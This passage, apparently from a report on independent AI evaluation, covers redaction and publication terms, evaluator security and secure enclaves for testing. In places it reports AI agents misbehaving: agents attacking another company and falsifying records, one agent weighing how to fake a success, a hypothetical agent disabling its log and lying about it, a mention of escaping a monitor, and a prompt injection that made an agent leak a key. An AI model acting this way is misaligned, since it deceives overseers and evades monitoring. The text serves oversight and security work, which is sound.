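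The limit on chain-of-thought excerpts had a more visible effect. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 raw excerpts, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public report, for intellectual property reasons. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets. The agents wrote in a clipped and ambiguous style, so the paraphrases often depend on how the investigators interpreted the original text. In one excerpt, an agent that had just learned to replace its commands considered whether this would let it fake a legitimate success. That excerpt wasn't among the thirty, and the investigators left it out because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

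A cap on the number of excerpts also makes evaluators choose the most striking ones, and readers can't tell how typical those are. Evaluators who have to accept a cap could choose some of the excerpts at random.

Other redactions made parts of the analysis impossible to check. Some agents' software environments restarted during the attack, which erased part of the record. The investigators first estimated that the restarts had affected 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents found the message board. They thought this figure overstated the lost activity, which they put at 3–4%. OpenAI redacted both the method for measuring the restarts and the reasons for lowering the estimate.

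The damage here was small because the investigators had a separate check. Two of the 100 messages they sampled at random came from periods lost to restarts, which fits the lower figure reasonably well. Without that sample, readers would have had to take the correction on trust. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. That redaction probably matters more, because training may have made the agents willing to attack another company.

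### Apollo's terms

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives the evaluator more explicit rights. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

It isn't entirely clear what happens if Apollo rejects a request. UA.News says OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes to support its conclusions, which suggests that OpenAI makes the final decision about evidence.

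The ban on redacting a finding because it is unfavourable is useful but easy to get around. Almost everything inside an AI company is confidential for some legitimate reason, and a developer can sincerely give that reason while also being glad to remove an embarrassing transcript. Apollo's right to explain redactions therefore probably protects readers more than the ban does. In the logging example, an evaluator with Apollo's terms could publish her conclusion that the agent sometimes disabled its log and lied about it. If the developer removed the rate and the transcripts, she could say that readers cannot judge how often this happened.

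### Why developers want to review reports

Developers have the strongest case for confidentiality when a report contains security details. If METR and Redwood had published exact instructions for escaping OpenAI's monitor before OpenAI fixed the monitor, anyone with access to the agents could have used them. A report may also expose people who had no say in the evaluation. For the Hugging Face report, OpenAI described how it had selected the transcripts and named outside services that nobody had publicly linked to the incident. The investigators omitted those names.

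Trade secrets are harder for outsiders to assess. OpenAI redacted figures on the length of the transcripts and the agents' budgets, as well as part of the name of the agent that organised much of the board, shown as "PHASEONE[big]". The missing part was presumably a clue to how much computing power the agent could use. A competitor might learn something from such details, but it is hard to say how much. CNA also cites companies' concern that evaluators working in their offices could carry proprietary information to rivals. Redaction does little to prevent this, because the evaluators have already seen the information.

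Developers also catch evaluators' mistakes. When OpenAI repeated the investigators' early search for whoever wrote 15 messages about the attack, it found six where they had found three. The evidence was still seriously incomplete, but without OpenAI's help the investigators would probably have kept the lower figure.

Comments on accuracy can easily turn into comments on presentation. Wijk and colleagues write that they responded to OpenAI's feedback by making corrections and editing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these edits surely improved the report. OpenAI knows more than the evaluators about how its transcripts were stored, but it has no special expertise in how alarming a finding should sound, and it has an obvious interest in softening it. It makes sense to let the developer insist on removing genuine secrets and only advise on everything else.

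### Why evaluators want limits on review

OpenAI argues, in a statement quoted by ITPro, that public reports from independent assessments can give people a clearer view of how companies manage risk. They do so only if readers can see how much the developer removed. When a report gives a conclusion without its evidence, readers have to rely on the evaluator's reputation, and other specialists can't find its errors. A general power of approval also lets a developer publish the reports it likes and block the others, which makes the public record look better than the full set of evaluation results.

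Delaying a report can do similar damage to deleting parts of it. A warning about a model is most useful before people start to rely on it, so a developer that takes three months to approve a report makes it much less useful.

If evaluators demanded the right to publish everything, developers would show them less. The Hugging Face investigators read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which OpenAI would hardly have provided if they could have published them all. The best agreement for evaluators usually gives them broad access and full control over their conclusions but lets the developer withhold particular pieces of evidence from publication, provided that the evaluators can tell readers what kind of evidence is missing and how much that matters.

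Evaluators should also try to keep access to the data until the report comes out. Wijk and colleagues did much of their writing and revision after leaving OpenAI's offices. They say they aren't certain which agent assigned the search for Hugging Face credentials, because they were no longer on site when they added that story. Evaluators who have lost access also can't easily check a developer's factual corrections against the records.

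OpenAI read several drafts of the Hugging Face report and used the investigation in its own report on the incident. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before both came out on 26 August. It would be fairer if each side could read what the other planned to say about the evaluation.

### How the need for access affects a report

An evaluator can follow every rule and still soften a report because it wants the developer to invite it back. Wijk and colleagues admit to something similar. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" while they were drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

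The admission makes the report more trustworthy in one respect, since few organisations would volunteer it. But outsiders can't tell which decisions the authors had in mind, which might include choosing a gentler word or giving up an argument over a redaction. The authors clearly didn't hide the main facts, since the published report describes the attack and the falsified records in detail. Any effect is more likely to be on the emphasis, and a reader would need the earlier drafts to find it.

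A developer that dislikes a report can decline the next evaluation without breaking any agreement, and independent funding doesn't prevent this. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but it still needs developers to give it access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a few evaluations done without company involvement, such as those of DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, but this works only for models that the public can already use.

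Some evidence suggests that evaluators can criticize a developer without losing access. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material, said that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic still shared non-public data with METR again and agreed to host its staff. But Anthropic is only one developer, and it had publicly committed to outside scrutiny. A developer under more commercial pressure might react differently.

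METR (2026) also documented the history of that review well, publishing an original and an updated version, each with an appendix on the review process and the differences between the two. It promised another update if changes in Anthropic's revised public report materially affected METR's opinions.

A contract that covers several assessments would reduce an evaluator's dependence on the developer's goodwill, because the developer couldn't end the relationship over a single report. It also helps if the person at the evaluator who decides which redactions to contest doesn't manage that relationship. Neither measure completely removes the incentive to please the developer.

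### Rules to put in the agreement

The company and the evaluator should agree on publication rules before testing starts, when neither knows whether the results will be embarrassing. The deadlines for the company's comments can be fairly short. OpenAI took between one and five days to return each round of comments on the Hugging Face report, so ten working days to review a first draft is generous.

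1. **Conclusions.** The evaluator decides on its conclusions, wording and level of confidence. The developer may comment on accuracy. The evaluator will answer each comment but doesn't have to accept it.
2. **Grounds for redaction.** The developer may remove only details that would help someone attack a system or cause serious harm, trade secrets that it marked as such when it shared them, personal or customer data, other people's confidential information, and anything it has a legal duty to withhold. It may not remove a passage because it is unfavourable. It gives a written reason for each redaction and first considers whether a paraphrase or a range of numbers would be enough.
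3. **Deadlines.** The developer has ten working days to review the first draft and three for each later one. If it misses a deadline, the evaluator may publish, but keeps back security details until the developer or the referee has dealt with them. A security redaction ends when the developer has fixed the problem, or after 90 days unless the referee extends it.
4. **Public note.** The evaluator may publish the number of redactions, the ground for each, and what readers can no longer check as a result. It may also say that the developer delayed or blocked a report. The developer may edit this note only where the note itself would reveal a secret.
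5. **Access during review.** The evaluator keeps access to the data until publication. The developer stores a sealed copy of the first draft, which the referee may compare with the final report.
6. **Statements by the developer.** The developer shows the evaluator anything it plans to publish about the evaluation, at least three working days in advance.
7. **Disputes.** A named executive has two working days to settle a disagreement. After that it goes to a referee, whom both sides chose before the work began and who may read the unredacted report. The referee decides within five working days. Meanwhile the evaluator may publish the undisputed parts and say that a dispute is pending.
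8. **Public authorities.** Nothing in the agreement prevents the evaluator from reporting a serious danger to a public authority.

The referee needs technical knowledge and must have no business with either side, so few people may qualify. Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI, in which disputes can go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, is easier to set up but leaves the decision with the developer's side. If a developer rejects some of these rules, the evaluator should give up the public note last, because without it readers won't know that anything is missing.

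Under these rules, the evaluator in the logging example could publish something like this:

> In 12 of 300 runs, the agent switched off its activity log and told the user that logging was on. We tested the checkpoint of 3 March, which differs slightly from the released model. The developer removed two passages. The first gives the command the agent used, which still works on some customers' systems. We will publish the command by 15 July. The second gives the agent's computing budget, which the developer regards as a trade secret. Without this figure, readers can't judge whether the behaviour would also occur in shorter tasks. The developer considers the behaviour harmless because there is a second log, which we did not test.

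## Securing the evaluator's access to models, code and data

The developer and the evaluator also have to agree on where the evaluator works, whose machines she uses and what she may copy. Publication rules don't stop a thief who has her password, or protect a database that a researcher leaves open to the internet by mistake. The right terms depend on what the developer could lose and who might take it.

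### What can be lost, and to whom

| What could get out | What somebody could do with it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model without safeguards and train it further |
| Training methods and architecture | Build a similar model more cheaply |
| Access to an unreleased or helpful-only model | Use its abilities, for example in cyberattacks, until the developer cuts off the access |
| Details of safeguards | Get around the filters on a public product |
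| User data | Read or publish customers' private conversations |

A developer can cancel a stolen key in minutes and repair a filter once it knows the attack, but it can't recall leaked weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA, a model that Meta sent to approved outside researchers in February 2023 without restricting access to the underlying files. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

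METR (2026) sorts the company data it handles into four classes by sensitivity. The lowest class covers what METR has already published. The second covers unpublished results from public models and the keys to those models. The third covers outputs from private models, hidden chains of thought, and the keys that give access to them. The highest covers information about architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. This order makes sense because a developer can cancel a leaked key, but a rival that learns a training method can keep using it.

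*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI) describes who might take models, code or data by rating each threat from 1 to 5 on two scales. One scale measures the attacker's capacity, from hobby hackers to well-funded state campaigns, and the other measures how much the threat depends on someone intending harm.

| Threat | Capacity | Intent |
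|---|---|---|
| Someone accidentally posts a key in public | 1 | 1 |
| An evaluator stores login details carelessly | 3 | 2 |
| A criminal tricks an evaluator into revealing a password | 2 | 4 |
| A contractor with a grudge leaks or sabotages | 1 | 5 |
| A state breaks into the evaluator's systems | 5 | 5 |

The scores are Tlaie and Farrell's judgement, but they help in choosing defences. A contractor with a grudge already has a password, so he needs little skill and stronger passwords won't stop him. Giving him an account with narrower access will at least limit what he can take. A small non-profit has poor odds against a state whatever it does, so the best protection is probably for the evaluator not to hold the most valuable material at all.

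### A reported leak and two near misses

In April 2026 a small group in a private online forum reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they got in on the day of the announcement with the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds that they guessed the model's location and had information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

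This is the closest thing to a documented case in 2026 of outsiders reaching an unreleased model through a tester's access, but it remains unverified. Both accounts rely on Bloomberg, which cited a person familiar with the matter and had seen documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor. It doesn't appear to have published its findings.

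If the report is right, the contractor's account had more access than his job required, and the model was protected by keeping its location secret. An account should open only the models it is approved for, even if its user knows the address of another.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen". About 40 companies had access to Mythos, which he thought probably meant thousands of people. If each person has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 0.6% with six people and about 86% with 2,000. An embedded evaluation adds only a few people to the total, although they may see more than a customer does.

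METR's two incidents are better documented because METR published its own account. In March 2026, a researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal rented server, which also held a METR key for public models. The app on the server had a flaw that silently disabled the login. An attacker found the flaw, prompted one of the agents to reveal the key, and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

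That is nearly $29,000 a day, but METR didn't notice at first because it often runs very large evaluations and is used to strange error messages from unreleased models. It also couldn't set a spending limit on this kind of key. An alert for any day above $10,000 without a scheduled evaluation would probably have exposed the theft quickly, but METR needed the developer to provide that feature. The damage was small because the key gave access only to public models.

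In May, attackers began a sustained campaign against METR, possibly to gain access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages to staff, and used AI agents to look for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left one of its databases open to queries through its public transcript viewer. The database was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some outputs from sensitive ones.

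The attackers tried the exposed address in passing. METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug that would have let them read unpublished data. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it to METR, which paid a bounty.

METR's separation of sensitive from ordinary data limited the loss in March, but by May somebody had put sensitive data in the less protected area. Evaluators who rely on this kind of separation should regularly search the less protected area for sensitive data.

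### Four ways to give access

A developer can let the evaluator query a model over the internet, give her a remote workspace, lend her a computer, or have her work under supervision in its offices. Whichever it chooses, a few controls are nearly always worth having:

- **Named accounts.** Each person has her own login, protected by a physical security key, so the developer can cancel one account without stopping the whole team.
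- **Least privilege.** Each account opens only what its owner needs for the agreed questions.
- **Expiry.** Access ends automatically on the last agreed day unless someone renews it.
- **Logging.** The developer records who opened what, and someone actually reads the records.
- **No copying.** Sensitive material leaves the developer's systems only after a check.

The four arrangements differ mainly in what the evaluator can take away and how freely she can work.

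| Arrangement | What it protects | How secrets can still get out | Cost to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote API | Weights, code and training data | A stolen key, or transcripts on the evaluator's machines | The evaluator sees little besides the model's answers |
| Dedicated remote environment | Also transcripts and any code or data she examines | Photographs of the screen, or malware on her own computer | She has to move her tools in and wait for approval to take results out |
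| Developer-issued device | Also against malware on her own computer | Photographs, or theft of the device while it is unlocked | The developer may be able to read her notes and drafts |
| Supervised work on site | Also against theft of the device outside the office | What she remembers or writes down | Few people, fixed hours, and somebody watching |

An API, a connection through which one program sends requests to another, is the cheapest arrangement for both sides. The weights stay on the developer's servers, but someone who collects enough answers could train a rival model to imitate the original. Developers therefore look for suspicious patterns of queries, and an evaluation that sends the same dangerous request 3,000 times looks a lot like an attack. The evaluator can give the developer a rough schedule of her large runs without revealing what she is testing. The developer can then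 raise her usage limits on those days and investigate heavy use on other days.

In a dedicated remote environment, the evaluator works on the developer's servers through a window on her own screen. The developer can let her read code or training data while blocking downloads. It can also slow the connection, which Tlaie and Farrell recommend along with isolating the network. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and data can leave at no more than 100 kilobytes per second, copying the weights would take about 116 days, and someone would probably notice. A 50-kilobyte list of ways around the safeguards would take half a second to copy, so the developer has to check small files by reading them.

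Reviewing exports can delay the work. If the evaluator has to wait two days for permission to export each chart, she will export fewer charts and may stop sharing early results with colleagues. The scope of work can set a deadline of a few hours for reviewing routine exports. The company could approve summary statistics automatically and have a person review transcripts and code.

A developer-issued laptop removes the risk that malware on the evaluator's own computer will record her screen. It also lets the developer install monitoring software, which can weaken the evaluator's independence. The developer could read a draft conclusion before she has finished testing it, or find out which employee contacted her privately. She should keep a second device, with no confidential files on it, for discussions with her own organisation and with the developer's employees who want to raise concerns.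 The developer can restrict access to the laptop's logs to security staff who have no part in the evaluation.

Tlaie and Farrell prefer that evaluators work on site because this gives the developer the most control over its material. They think voluntary visits are already possible, but that a general requirement isn't yet feasible because no international authority could oversee it and governments may see foreign inspectors as spies. Working on site also lets evaluators use infrastructure that the developer can't securely share. The Frontier Model Forum notes that without such infrastructure, outsiders may be unable to reproduce some of the developer's tests exactly.

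API access is probably enough for most tests of what a model can do, with keys that are assigned to named users and have usage caps. A remote environment seems the best default for code, training data and raw transcripts, since a whole team can use it and little material leaves the company. On-site visits make sense for the most sensitive systems, or when the evaluator needs to see how staff do their work.

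### Two exercises inside companies

METR and Redwood's exercise at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August 2026, used the strictest of these arrangements. According to CNA, each organisation's researcher had access to OpenAI's internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site, and they worked on its devices, which "never left the premises".

Earlier in the year, METR's David Rein had spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents. According to METR, Anthropic gave him substantial access to relevant systems and information, and its staff answered questions and gave feedback throughout. Anthropic received Rein's full report, and only some METR staff received a redacted version. In both exercises, the evaluators found weaknesses and reported them to the company.

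The two engagements were about equally long and concerned similar systems, but it's hard to tell which had tighter security because METR's account of the Anthropic exercise doesn't mention escorts or devices. The most visible control in that account is a limit on who inside METR could read the report. This reduces leaks, but it also means fewer colleagues can find mistakes.

Sending one researcher has the same disadvantage. At OpenAI, the two organisations' researchers could at least check each other's work if both saw the same material, but Rein was METR's only person at Anthropic. Companies that want to limit the number of visitors could admit two people and let a third read their notes in the office at the end. The third person adds little risk because she needs access for only a day or two.

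An employee who escorts an evaluator can prevent her from opening unrelated systems or photographing a screen, but also learns which files interest her and which staff she talks to. If the escort comes from the team under review, that team may find out what she suspects before she has tested it. The developer should choose an escort from its security staff, who should leave the room during interviews.

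### The RUSI taskforce's framework

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It draws on 39 experts and three online workshops held between October and December 2025. Participants came from AI companies, evaluation organisations, cybersecurity and government. Google supported the project. The report covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and leaves out evaluations by regulators.

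The taskforce sorts the risks of outside access into seven categories. Most of its examples come from ordinary cybercrime or industrial disputes, because few companies disclose incidents involving evaluators.

| Risk | Example | Some of the recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft: copying the weights, or training an imitation on the model's answers | OpenAI's claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used its models this way | Environments without exports, session logs, screening of staff |
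| Capability reconstruction: learning enough about the method to build a similar model | US charges that a former Google employee stole details of its AI data centres | Separate compartments, approval based on need, review of query patterns |
| Model manipulation: changing the model so that it behaves differently for everyone | WormGPT, a criminals' chatbot whose maker claimed to have trained an open model on malware data | None under this heading |
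| Jailbreak: getting around the safeguards | A flaw that let hidden instructions in an email make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data | Isolated fine-tuning, time limits, agreed rules for disclosure |
| Accidental exposure | The LLaMA leak | Security training, software that blocks leaks, duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | The theft in 2025 of login tokens from a chatbot linked to Salesforce | Several login factors, hardware keys, alerts for unusual activity |
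| Access persistence: access that outlasts the engagement | An openly accessible folder that an Anthropic contractor had left online | Automatic expiry, checklists for departing staff |

The last two can make any of the others worse. The framework lists an eighth category, weaponisation, as a possible outcome of the rest.

It then rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access. The ability to change a model's internals has the worst ratings, with high ones for manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation and persistence. Reading training data is rated high for reconstruction and accidental exposure, and ordinary queries are rated high only for jailbreaks.

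Access to evaluation results is among the least dangerous types overall, but it still scores high for accidental exposure. METR's second incident fits that rating, since the data it nearly lost were evaluation outputs. Evaluators may treat their own results as safer than the developer's files, even when those results include text generated by a private model.

The framework identifies write access to the model as the greatest danger, yet its table of controls has no row for manipulation. The nearest control is fine-tuning in an isolated environment, which it lists under jailbreaks. A developer can fill this gap fairly easily by letting the evaluator change only a temporary copy of the model and deleting the copy afterwards.

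Hurel and colleagues also assign every technical control to the developer and make most procedures and contract terms a joint responsibility. But both of METR's incidents happened on the evaluator's side, where the developer had no control over a researcher's personal server or METR's database, so evaluators need technical controls of their own.

### Which recommendations are untested

Both publications recommend several layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't expose everything. They advise combining technical controls with staff training and contracts, giving people only the access they need, and planning for careless insiders as well as attackers. Both also favour secure enclaves, protected parts of a processor that hide their contents from the machine's operator. The main difference is that the RUSI taskforce starts from what the evaluator can access, while Tlaie and Farrell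 put more weight on where she works and rely more on cryptography.

Their agreement is some evidence, but it is expert opinion, and neither publication measures how much any control reduces the chance of a leak. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and want to refine them with real data from evaluations. Other industries have long used security keys, expiring accounts and logs, which is a good reason to use them now. It is less clear how much these controls slow evaluators down or how often they cause them to miss findings.

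Several more advanced tools are further from use. Homomorphic encryption would let an evaluator test a model while all its data stays encrypted, but Tlaie and Farrell think it is far from ready for modern language models. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that a model passed a test without revealing how the model works. Researchers have proposed versions for machine learning, but as of 2025 nobody had shown that they work for the largest models. Tlaie and Farrell also suggest recording each step of an evaluation on a blockchain, a shared log that is very hard to alter. They consider this feasible but see problems with scaling and integration. For most engagements, an ordinary log would probably be enough if the developer and the evaluator each kept a copy.

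Another suggestion, differential privacy, could damage an evaluation if the two sides use it carelessly. It adds random noise to published figures so that readers can't work out individual records. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model lied in 12 of 300 runs. At a strict setting (ε = 0.1, where a smaller ε gives more privacy), the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14, so the published count could easily be 0 or 26. At ε = 1, the standard deviation falls to about 1.4, and the published count would probably stay close to 12. Noise makes sense for statistics about customers, but there is little reason to add it to a count of a model's lies in artificial tests.

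### What the evaluator owes the developer

Evaluators who ask for more access should be able to show that they can protect it. The RUSI taskforce recommends assessing an evaluator's security before the developer grants any access. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an auditor examines the design of an organisation's security controls on a single date. Such a certificate is useful, but it can't show whether a researcher will later put an access key on a personal server.

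The evaluator should accept at least the following duties:

1. **Vetting.** She gives the developer the names of everyone who will have access, along with their current clients and financial interests in AI companies. Both sides agree in advance what would disqualify someone.
2. **Devices.** Her team uses only approved machines and servers for the developer's data and keys. METR tightened its rules on this after the March incident and now requires a security review before researchers put an application on the public internet.
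3. **Internal barriers.** Colleagues outside the project can't open its files. Public websites run on separate systems, as METR's now do, so that a mistake on a website can't expose internal data.
4. **Incident reports.** She tells the developer within 24 hours if she suspects a leak, even if she doesn't yet know the cause. The developer has the same duty towards her.
5. **Return of data.** She keeps a list of what she holds. On an agreed date she returns or deletes it, confirms this in writing, and checks that her old accounts no longer work.

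After the March theft, METR alerted the company concerned and kept it informed while a security firm, Calif, checked METR's findings. METR also cut off the researcher's access, replaced the exposed credentials, and copied the laptop's contents for the investigation before wiping it. An organisation that wipes a machine without copying it first may never learn what the attacker took.

Evaluators have a reason to hide such incidents, since a developer might respond by ending the engagement. The agreement should therefore guarantee that an evaluator won't lose her access just for reporting an incident honestly and promptly. The developer could still suspend access while the two sides investigate, and could end the engagement over serious negligence.

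Deleting data can make findings harder to defend. If the developer disputes a figure six months later, the evaluator may need the transcripts behind it. The developer can keep the transcripts in a sealed archive while the evaluator keeps only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the files. If anyone changes a transcript, the files will no longer match the hash. The evaluator should also have the right to reopen the archive when someone challenges the results.

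Security rules shouldn't stop people from reporting something dangerous they find. Tlaie and Farrell warn that legal safeguards must not weaken protection for whistleblowers. For example, an evaluator with a duty to return all data should still be allowed to preserve evidence for a public authority where the law permits it.

### Evaluators who also work for rivals

Even with all these controls, evaluators remember what they have seen. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes two measures under discussion in October 2026 to prevent leaks to rivals. Employees would watch embedded evaluators as they work, and evaluators embedded at one company couldn't work at another at the same time.

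The fear is reasonable, because an evaluator who learns that a training method failed at one company could save another company months of work with a careless remark. The remark would not appear in any log, and she might not even remember where she learned the information. Watching what she reads does little to prevent this, since she can read a document for a legitimate reason and use what she learned months later.

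A ban on simultaneous work is more useful, but its drawbacks depend on whether it applies to individual people or whole organisations. A ban on whole organisations would have ruled out METR's Frontier Risk Report, because four companies gave METR access for it during the same weeks. It would also strain a field with only a few dozen organisations, and developers would probably end up with less experienced evaluators.

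If the ban covers only the individuals inside each company, METR can still send different people to different developers and keep their files apart. A senior person will usually have to see material from more than one company to compare them, but can work from summaries that leave out training methods. The developer could also ask people who have seen the most sensitive material to wait a few months before working inside a rival. If it wants a long wait, it should pay for it through a fund that neither it nor the evaluator controls, since many evaluators can't afford to keep staff idle and some, like METR, don't accept payment from developers.

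## Testing when each side has secrets to keep from the other

A developer needs to protect its model and the code that runs it, and an evaluator needs to protect the test questions. The questions lose their value if they enter a later model's training data, because that model may repeat memorized answers instead of working them out.

Test data seems to leak often. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models, and a finding that leaks inflate scores more in larger models.

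If a model can answer 60% of a 200-question test and has memorised 50 of the answers, it will get those 50 right plus about 90 of the other 150, and score 70%. On a test of dangerous knowledge, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A model trained on the prompts from a safeguards test can look safer than it is, because it may refuse those prompts and still answer similar ones. The second error is worse, because it might lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

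Some test questions are dangerous in themselves. A good test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may describe the steps that attackers find hardest, and a government can't send classified questions to a company's ordinary servers. Beers and Toner (2025) point out in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that private auditors also have a commercial interest in secrecy, since they could treat their prompts as intellectual property.

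### Promises, held-back questions and score-only reports

The easiest protection to set up is zero data retention, in which the developer promises not to store the evaluator's prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI gives this to outside testers "where needed". The developer's servers still receive the prompts in readable form, so the evaluator has to trust that every system handling them follows the rule. She should ask whether the promise covers safety filters, error logs and backups, and whether staff may make exceptions to investigate misuse. She also has to keep her own transcripts, because the developer will have none to check if the two sides later dispute a figure.

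In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write for Google DeepMind that such promises and contracts have long kept test prompts confidential. In their technical report with Trask, they warn that prompts could still enter training data by accident.

An evaluator can detect a leak by holding back part of the test. She splits the questions at random, uses one half for regular testing, and doesn't show the other half to any model until she needs it. Suppose a new model scores 80% on 200 used questions and 65% on 200 fresh ones. The gap is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 questions in each half, the same gap would be less than two standard errors, and she couldn't confidently rule out chance. The method finds a leak only after it has happened, and the second half stops being fresh once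 she sends it to the developer's servers.

Readers have to trust the evaluator as well, because they can't inspect questions that she keeps secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. Scale AI, a data company, developed it with the US government's AI testing centre and withheld the data so that models couldn't learn it. Scale reports that the best models were right about 67% of the time. Without the questions, outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining 33% comes from mistakes in the answer key. Truong, Wang and colleagues argue more generally in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that private tests avoid one problem but raise issues of trust. An evaluator can ease these by having a few outside specialists review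 the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and by publishing questions she no longer uses.

Reporting only scores keeps the questions and answers from circulating, but somebody still has to run the test. If the developer runs it, the evaluator has to trust the developer to use the right model and not keep the questions. A neutral organisation can run it instead. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme in which data owners submit unpublished tests and developers submit models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and gives both groups performance results. Both groups then have to trust NIST, which becomes a target for thieves because it holds secrets from both.

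Even when a test is secret, a developer can try many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues mention one company that tried 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published only the top version's score. If 27 versions each have a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on a 200-question test, luck alone will raise the best score to about 57%. The evaluator should therefore be free to publish every version's score.

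### How a secure enclave works

With a secure enclave, neither side has to show its secrets to the other or to a neutral tester. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key that the machine's owner can't read. Remote attestation proves which program the enclave is running. Without that proof, an evaluator might send her questions to a program that copies them.

OpenMined, a non-profit, develops PySyft, free software that manages this process between two organisations. Imagine that a government institute has 200 secret multiple-choice questions about handling viruses, and a developer has an unreleased model. They could proceed as follows:

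1. **Agree on the result.** The program will release three totals: right, wrong and refused.
2. **Write the program with stand-ins.** The developer supplies a small public model that works the same way, and the institute supplies invented questions about baking. The institute's programmer finds that the model writes "(B)" where her program expects "B". In the real run, this bug would have marked every answer wrong, and nobody could have looked at the answers to find out why.
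3. **Inspect the program.** The developer checks that it can't send out the weights. The institute checks that it can't save the questions. Both approve the same version.
4. **Check the enclave.** One side starts it. As each layer of software loads, the chip calculates its hash, then signs the list of hashes with a key that comes from secrets built into the chip. Both sides compare the hashes with those of the software they approved. Each also supplies a random number that the signed report must contain, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
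5. **Send the secrets.** The report includes a temporary public key, which ties each side's encrypted connection to this enclave. The developer sends the model and the institute sends the questions.
6. **Run the test.** The enclave runs the program, releases the three totals and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

Say the totals are 90 right, 30 wrong and 80 refused. The model got 75% of the questions it answered right, but the institute knows little about the other 80. It can ask to repeat the test with a helpful-only version of the model. Because the two sides agreed to release only totals, the institute can't read the answers to see what the model misunderstood.

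Step 3 is difficult because the code that runs a model may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer hide parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and that none of these operations can send data out. The evaluator can hide parts of her scoring method in the same way.

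### The trial with GPT-2

OpenMined tried an early version of this procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The test used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's questions, so it involved no real secrets from either side.

A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the dataset, then submitted the code with rules for its inputs, outputs and running conditions. Staff at both organisations had to approve the code and the rules before anything could run, and could check the enclave through an attestation service. Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the dataset. Only the researcher who started the test received the result.

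Beers and Toner write that running the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave. In OpenMined's own account, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that the whole joint process took only 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The other 96% or so of the time was spent on human steps, even though the participants were agreeing on a toy example. Lawyers and security teams would probably need far longer to approve a test with real secrets.

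The trial showed that two organisations could jointly approve a test and have an enclave enforce their decision, but it showed little about the largest models, which don't fit on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, so it would take 13 80-gigabyte NVIDIA H100 chips just to hold it. The chips then have to exchange data constantly, and the timing could reveal something about the model's design even if the data is encrypted. The researcher in the trial could also see GPT-2's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide for a private model. OpenMined listed both as problems for future work, so Beers and Toner seem a little optimistic in judging that the "foundational research challenges" had already been addressed.

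### The first tests with real secrets

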